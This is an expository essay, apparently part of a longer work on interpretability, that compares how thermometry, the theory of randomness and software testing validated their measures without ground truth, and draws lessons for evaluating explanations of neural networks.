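A thermometer measures temperature indirectly, for example by the height of a column of liquid. Instrument makers marked the column at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into 100 equal degrees. This works if the liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises, but different liquids expand differently. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50°C, one filled with alcohol reads 44°C and one with water reads 26°C.

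When thermometers disagree, at most one of them can be right, and the only way to learn the true temperature is to use a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang called this the problem of nomic measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, give the problem's general form. Researchers want to measure X but can observe only Y, so they need a law that connects the two, and they cannot test that law without already knowing some values of X. Measuring an explanation's faithfulness poses the same problem, since nobody can compare the explanation with the network's true reasoning.

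In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water to produce known temperatures. Equal amounts at 0°C and 100°C, for example, should give 50°C. In a mixture calculated to be at 40°C, the mercury thermometer read 38.6°C, the alcohol 33.7°C and the water 19.2°C, so De Luc preferred mercury. But his calculation, and therefore his test, depended on the assumption that a given amount of heat warms water by the same number of degrees at any temperature. John Dalton thought the mixtures must be warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy, who held a different theory of heat, thought they must be cooler.

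### What Regnault's test eliminated

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same circumstances. Regnault called this comparability. It is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient.

| Thermometers compared | Temperature on the air thermometer | Difference in readings |
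|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal and mercury in ordinary glass | 350°C | 6.5°C |
| Air at two different densities | About 340°C | 0.3°C |
| Air and sulphurous acid gas | About 320°C | 3.0°C |

Mercury failed because glass also expands when heated, and some kinds expand more than others. Air passed even when Regnault changed its density. The last row compares two types of thermometer and shows that not all gases are interchangeable. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

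The test could not show that air expands evenly with temperature. Every air thermometer relies on that assumption, so they could all agree even if it were false. Regnault's comparisons also stopped at about 340°C, according to NYU's notes on a later part of the book. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) concludes that Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but not that they were correct.

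Regnault was also fortunate that the test left a clear winner. Several types of thermometer might each have been consistent while disagreeing with one another, or every type might have failed. Chang observes that a test with few assumptions may not produce a verdict, but that the verdict is more trustworthy when it does. Attribution methods can also be consistent and still disagree with each other, as the gradient and gradient times input do.

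Regnault did make one assumption, that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. Neither logic nor experiment can prove it, but a bath of water with two temperatures is hard to imagine. The assumption is less safe for attributions, because two correct attributions for the same input could answer different questions. A test that requires explanations to agree is therefore fair only after researchers have settled which question they should answer.

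### How Kelvin's definition followed

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted that Regnault had solved the practical problem. But in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), Thomson called the air thermometer's scale an "arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" because it depended on one substance. He wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

The solution came from Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. Thomson therefore defined a degree so that a unit of heat passing down through one degree would produce the same work anywhere on the scale.

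This scale differed substantially from the familiar one. A reading of 200°C on the air thermometer corresponded to about 180 degrees on Thomson's scale. Thomson later accepted James Joule's view that an engine converts some of its heat into work, and in 1854 proposed a second definition:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. If it takes in 400 units and gives out 300, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, for example 400 and 300 degrees above absolute zero.

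Thomson's second scale agreed with the air thermometer to within about 0.4°C at 300°C, partly by design. Experiments had suggested that a quantity in Carnot's theory was almost exactly inversely proportional to the air thermometer's reading, measured from absolute zero, and Thomson defined his scale so that the relation was exact. The air thermometer, which had survived Regnault's test, therefore helped shape the definition that physicists later used to correct it.

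The correction also shows that air thermometers, which agreed with one another to within about 0.3°C, shared an error of roughly the same size. The error happened to be small, but Regnault could not have detected it by comparing air thermometers with one another, however many he used.

### Correcting the measure and the concept

Thomson's definition was hard to apply because nobody can build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson used gases instead. An ideal gas would measure absolute temperature exactly, so they needed to know how far real gases depart from the ideal. They forced gas through a narrow opening and measured how much it cooled, but this required a thermometer, the instrument they were trying to correct.

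NYU's notes describe a way around this circularity, which Chang credits to Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier. For a real gas with pressure p and volume v,

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where R is a constant and φ is a small correction. At standard pressure, the experiments gave φ = 0.001173 × (273.7 / T)³, so a researcher needs T to calculate φ and φ to calculate T. Suppose that pv/R is 300. The researcher first guesses that T is also 300, which makes φ about 0.00089 and raises T to 300.267. Recalculating φ with this new value changes T by less than 0.001. The initial guess was wrong, but it was good enough to correct itself.

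Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start with a system of knowledge they suspect is flawed, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to improve the system. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on a pair of glasses while looking through them, according to NYU's notes.

The concept of temperature began with sensations of hot and cold and changed along with the instruments. People first built thermoscopes, which showed changes in temperature without assigning numbers to them. Thermoscopes exposed errors in people's sensations. For example, Isaac (2019) notes in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that caves feel warmer in winter but are actually warmer in summer. Thermometers added numbers, and Thomson's theory gave the numbers a meaning that did not depend on any particular substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement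 in Science* describes how scientists answered two questions together, what temperature is and what counts as measuring it. The process has continued, and metrologists now define the kelvin by fixing the value of a physical constant.

Iteration fails if the corrections grow with each round or if different gases lead to different temperatures. Chang therefore thinks researchers must check that the corrections shrink for each gas and that the gases converge on the same scale.

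Philosophers disagree about what such convergence shows. Chang holds that temperature had no true values until a successful way of measuring it created them. Isaac replies that when methods with different assumptions produce the same number, the number must reflect something stable in the world. For example, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jittering of particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan treated such jittering as noise in his measurements of charged oil drops, which led to a similar figure. Such agreement is stronger evidence than Regnault had, because his air thermometers all shared an assumption. It is still not conclusive, since different methods can share a bias.

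Explanation research could progress by iteration too, and its definitions and tests have already begun to correct each other. For instance, Sutter and colleagues' experiments with random networks exposed a weakness in unrestricted causal abstraction. But physicists could measure each correction in degrees and see whether the corrections were getting smaller. When someone repairs a saliency method or restricts a definition, no agreed scale shows whether the new version is closer to a correct explanation, or by how much.

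### What makes a sequence random

Work on randomness came closer to replacing a definition with a long enough suite of tests. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) begins this history with Richard von Mises, who asked in 1919 how mathematics could describe an individual random sequence, such as an endless series of coin tosses.

Von Mises proposed two requirements for a random sequence of coin tosses. First, the proportion of heads must approach a fixed limit. Second, the limit must stay the same if someone selects tosses by a rule that depends only on earlier tosses. If 1 stands for heads, the sequence 101010... meets the first requirement, with a limit of one half. It fails the second because every other toss is heads, so a gambler who bet on heads only for those tosses would always win.

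The second requirement is a suite of failure tests, one for each rule, and mathematicians had to decide which rules to include. Alonzo Church pointed out that if every mathematical function counts as a rule, no sequence passes, except in the trivial cases where the limit is 0 or 1, because for any sequence some function picks out exactly the 1s. Karl Popper and others suggested rules that look only at a fixed number of preceding terms. But an algorithm can easily construct a sequence that passes all of those tests, and von Mises did not accept that a predictable sequence could be random. Abraham Wald took a middle course by allowing only the rules constructible within a given logical system.

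In 1939, Jean Ville showed that Wald's suite was still too weak. For any list of rules of this kind, there is a sequence that passes them all but in which the proportion of 1s never falls below one half. In real coin tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails. Ville proposed testing sequences with betting strategies in general, including ones that vary the size of the bet. These can detect irregularities that selection rules miss.

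### When the complete suite is the definition

Each of these proposals left out a test that someone later thought of. Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, solved this by defining what a test is and including every one.

A test in this sense rejects sequences at increasingly strict levels of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. At the level of ⅛, it can reject at most one in eight of the possible sequences of any given length, so at most 128 of the 1,024 sequences of ten tosses. The test must also be effective, meaning that a computer program could list everything it rejects. One such test rejects sequences with too many or too few heads.

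Martin-Löf proved that a single universal test covers all the others. The proof works because a program can list every effective test. The universal test combines them, but lets each one reject a smaller share of sequences than the one before. If the total limit is 5%, the first test can reject up to 2.5% of sequences, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and so on. Together they reject at most 5%, however many tests there are. In a suite that lets every test reject 5%, the total can keep growing as tests are added.

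A rejection by a later test on the list carries over to the universal test at a less strict level, but the difference is a fixed number of levels for that test. If the later test rejects an infinite sequence at every level, the universal test therefore does too. Martin-Löf called an infinite sequence random if at some level the universal test does not reject it, so passing every effective test is the definition of randomness rather than evidence for it.

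Under this definition, a program can list the sequences that the universal test rejects at each level, but no program can determine in general the strictest level that a given sequence will fail. A rejection may always come later, just as a raven of another colour may always turn up. Martin-Löf showed that, for finite sequences, the result of the universal test is almost the same as a measure of how far a program can compress the sequence, and no program can compute that measure in general either.

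Mathematicians could build the complete suite because probability theory already let them calculate what proportion of sequences a test would wrongly reject, and the theory of computation let them define precisely which tests to include. Explanation researchers cannot say what proportion of correct explanations a test would reject, except where they planted the answer, and nobody has defined the class of all reasonable tests of an explanation.

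### Finite suites and next-bit prediction

People who need random numbers have to rely on tests they can run. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a suite of 15, which check, for example, how many 1s a sequence contains, how long its runs of identical digits are, and how often certain patterns appear. The binary digits of π can pass such a suite even though a short program produces all of them. Martin-Löf's universal test would reject them because it includes an effective test that compares a sequence with the digits of π. NIST could add that test, but infinitely many other computable sequences would remain. People can therefore use the suite to find faulty random number generators, but not to prove that a generator is good.

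Cryptographers found a way to cover more tests by accepting a weaker standard, under which a code is safe enough if no one can distinguish its random-looking digits from coin tosses in a practical amount of time. In 1982, Andrew Yao proved that it is enough to consider tests that try to predict the next digit from the earlier ones. If no efficient program can do this noticeably better than by guessing, no efficient test can distinguish the digits from coin tosses.

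The standard proof shows how to turn any successful test into a predictor. Suppose a test accepts 60% of a generator's 100-digit binary outputs but only 50% of truly random sequences. If the generator's digits are replaced with random ones, one position at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 10 percentage points over 100 steps, so at least one step lowers it by 0.1 points or more. A program can use the test to predict the generator's digit at that position correctly at least 50.1% of the time.

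Yao's theorem concerns every efficient predictor, including those nobody has written, so running one program cannot show that a generator is safe. Cryptographers instead argue that it is safe by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Because of the theorem, they still know which claim they need to support. A similar result for explanations would identify one kind of prediction, perhaps about the effects of interventions, that every incorrect explanation must sometimes get wrong in a way researchers could detect. The choice of prediction would matter, as it did for the two-pathway network.

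### Testing software without the right answer

Software testers have long accepted that they are looking for errors, not proof that a program is correct. In 1969, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. A program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

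Testers may also be unable to tell whether an output is right. Elaine Weyuker discussed this problem in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and people often write a program because they do not have one. A program that calculates the ten-billionth digit of π would be unnecessary if someone could look the digit up. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point about explanations.

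One solution is metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998. It checks whether the outputs for different inputs are related as they should be. For the sine function, sin(x) = sin(π − x), so a tester can run a program on 1 and on π − 1 and compare the results without knowing what sin(1) is. A program that uses the approximation x − x³/6 returns about 0.833 for the first input and 0.505 for the second, so at least one output must be wrong.

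Checking more relations catches more errors, but some incorrect programs can still pass every check. The table shows the results for a program f that is supposed to calculate sine.

| What the program calculates | f(x) = f(π − x) | f(−x) = −f(x) | f(x)² + f(π/2 − x)² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − x³/6 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| sin²x | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 2 sin x | Passes | Passes | Fails |
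| sin 3x | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A tester could catch sin 3x by adding the condition that f(x) is close to x when x is very small. Because sine has a definition, mathematicians can derive as many of these relations as they need and prove when a list of them fits only sine.

The weight randomization test for saliency maps resembles metamorphic testing, since it compares two maps without needing a correct one. The rule about sin(π − x) follows from the definition of sine, so a program that breaks it by more than a rounding error is wrong. But the rule that a map should change when the weights change comes from a looser idea of what the map is for, and it doesn't determine by how much. Binder and colleagues could therefore dispute a failure on the randomization test, whereas nobody could dispute that x − x³/6 fails the sine test.

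### Scoring a suite by the bugs it catches

Testers also need to know how good their tests are. One way to measure this is mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978. Testers make many copies of a program, plant a small bug in each one, and count how many of these mutants fail the tests.

Suppose a program classes people as adults if their age is at least 18. A mutant might require an age greater than 18. A suite that tries only the ages 10 and 30 will not notice the difference, so the tester learns that it needs a test with the age 18. Another mutant might require an age greater than 17. If all ages are whole numbers, this mutant does exactly what the original does, and no test should reject it. The score leaves out such equivalent mutants:

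mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

If testers plant 50 bugs, find that 5 of them don't change the program's behavior, and catch 36 of the rest, the score is 36/45, or 80%. They cannot always tell which of the uncaught bugs leave behavior unchanged, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave the same way. The score predicts how well the suite will catch real bugs only if the planted bugs are similar enough to real ones.

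Interpretability researchers can do the same with networks that have planted answers, or by damaging an explanation. Chanin in effect made a mutant by scrambling an SAE's decoder, and three of the six evaluations did not detect it. Testers do not need a correct explanation to make such mutants, but they do need to be sure that the damage makes the explanation worse. Scrambling clearly does, since it matches every direction with the wrong entry, but removing one component from a circuit might not, because that component may have been unnecessary.

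### Bugs in compilers

Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a processor can run, are among the most heavily tested software. Their developers mostly use fixed suites of test programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how much those suites had missed. They built Csmith, a tool that generates random programs in the language C, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs.

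The comparison works only if each program has exactly one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined and 52 for which a compiler may choose between several behaviours, so Csmith had to avoid generating programs whose output depended on any of them. When two compilers then disagreed, at least one was wrong, and with three or more, the researchers could take a majority vote among the outputs.

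Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly. One version of the widely used compiler GCC translated a simple comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority, which meant fixing them before releasing a new version.

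Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites are inadequate, and that Csmith succeeded partly because it combined language features in unusual ways. Adding random programs to the existing suites for the GCC and LLVM compilers barely increased how much of the compilers' code the tests ran. The suites already ran most of the faulty code, but not under the conditions that would expose the faults.

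Both compilers improved over the years. When the researchers ran a million random programs through ten versions of LLVM, the crash rate fell from 4.6% in the oldest to 0.002% in the newest. Some of this improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so a low failure rate on Csmith's programs is weaker evidence that a compiler handles other programs correctly. For example, Csmith did not generate text strings or calculations with decimals, so it could not find bugs in how compilers handled them.

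Voting has a weakness too, because it cannot detect a mistake that every compiler makes. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which they attributed to differences in how compilers represent programs internally. Explanation methods are often less independent, since several rely on the same gradients. They also have no common standard like the one all C compilers have to follow.

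### A compiler with a proof

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved mathematically that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Developers who want to prove a compiler correct, as well as test it, need a precise definition of "correct".

Csmith did find errors in CompCert. Six produced incorrect code and were in the compiler's first stage, which the proof did not cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of that stage. Two others arose because the proof, though valid, relied on a formal description of the processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. The next program in the chain rejected these faulty instructions, so they did no harm.

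The researchers found no bugs in the part of CompCert that optimizes code, although they had found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, its latest development version was the only compiler that Csmith could not catch translating a program incorrectly. CompCert's proof had removed a class of errors that remained in the other compilers after years of testing. The errors that testing did find in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover or in assumptions it relied on.

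### The fields compared

| | Temperature | Randomness | Software | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What were the tests derived from? | The principle that a body has one temperature at a time | The laws of probability | A specification, or relations that follow from one | Mostly judgements about what an explanation should do |
| Does one test cover the rest? | No | Yes, but nobody can fully compute it; next-bit prediction covers the efficient tests | No | None known |
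| Did theory later supply a definition? | Yes, from the theory of heat engines | Yes, as the complete set of effective tests | For some programs, as with CompCert | Only for particular questions, and people dispute some of the definitions |
| Can people plant known errors? | Only where they already trust a reference, such as melting ice | Yes, such as a biased or computable sequence | Yes, as mutants | Yes, in networks with planted answers or by damaging explanations |
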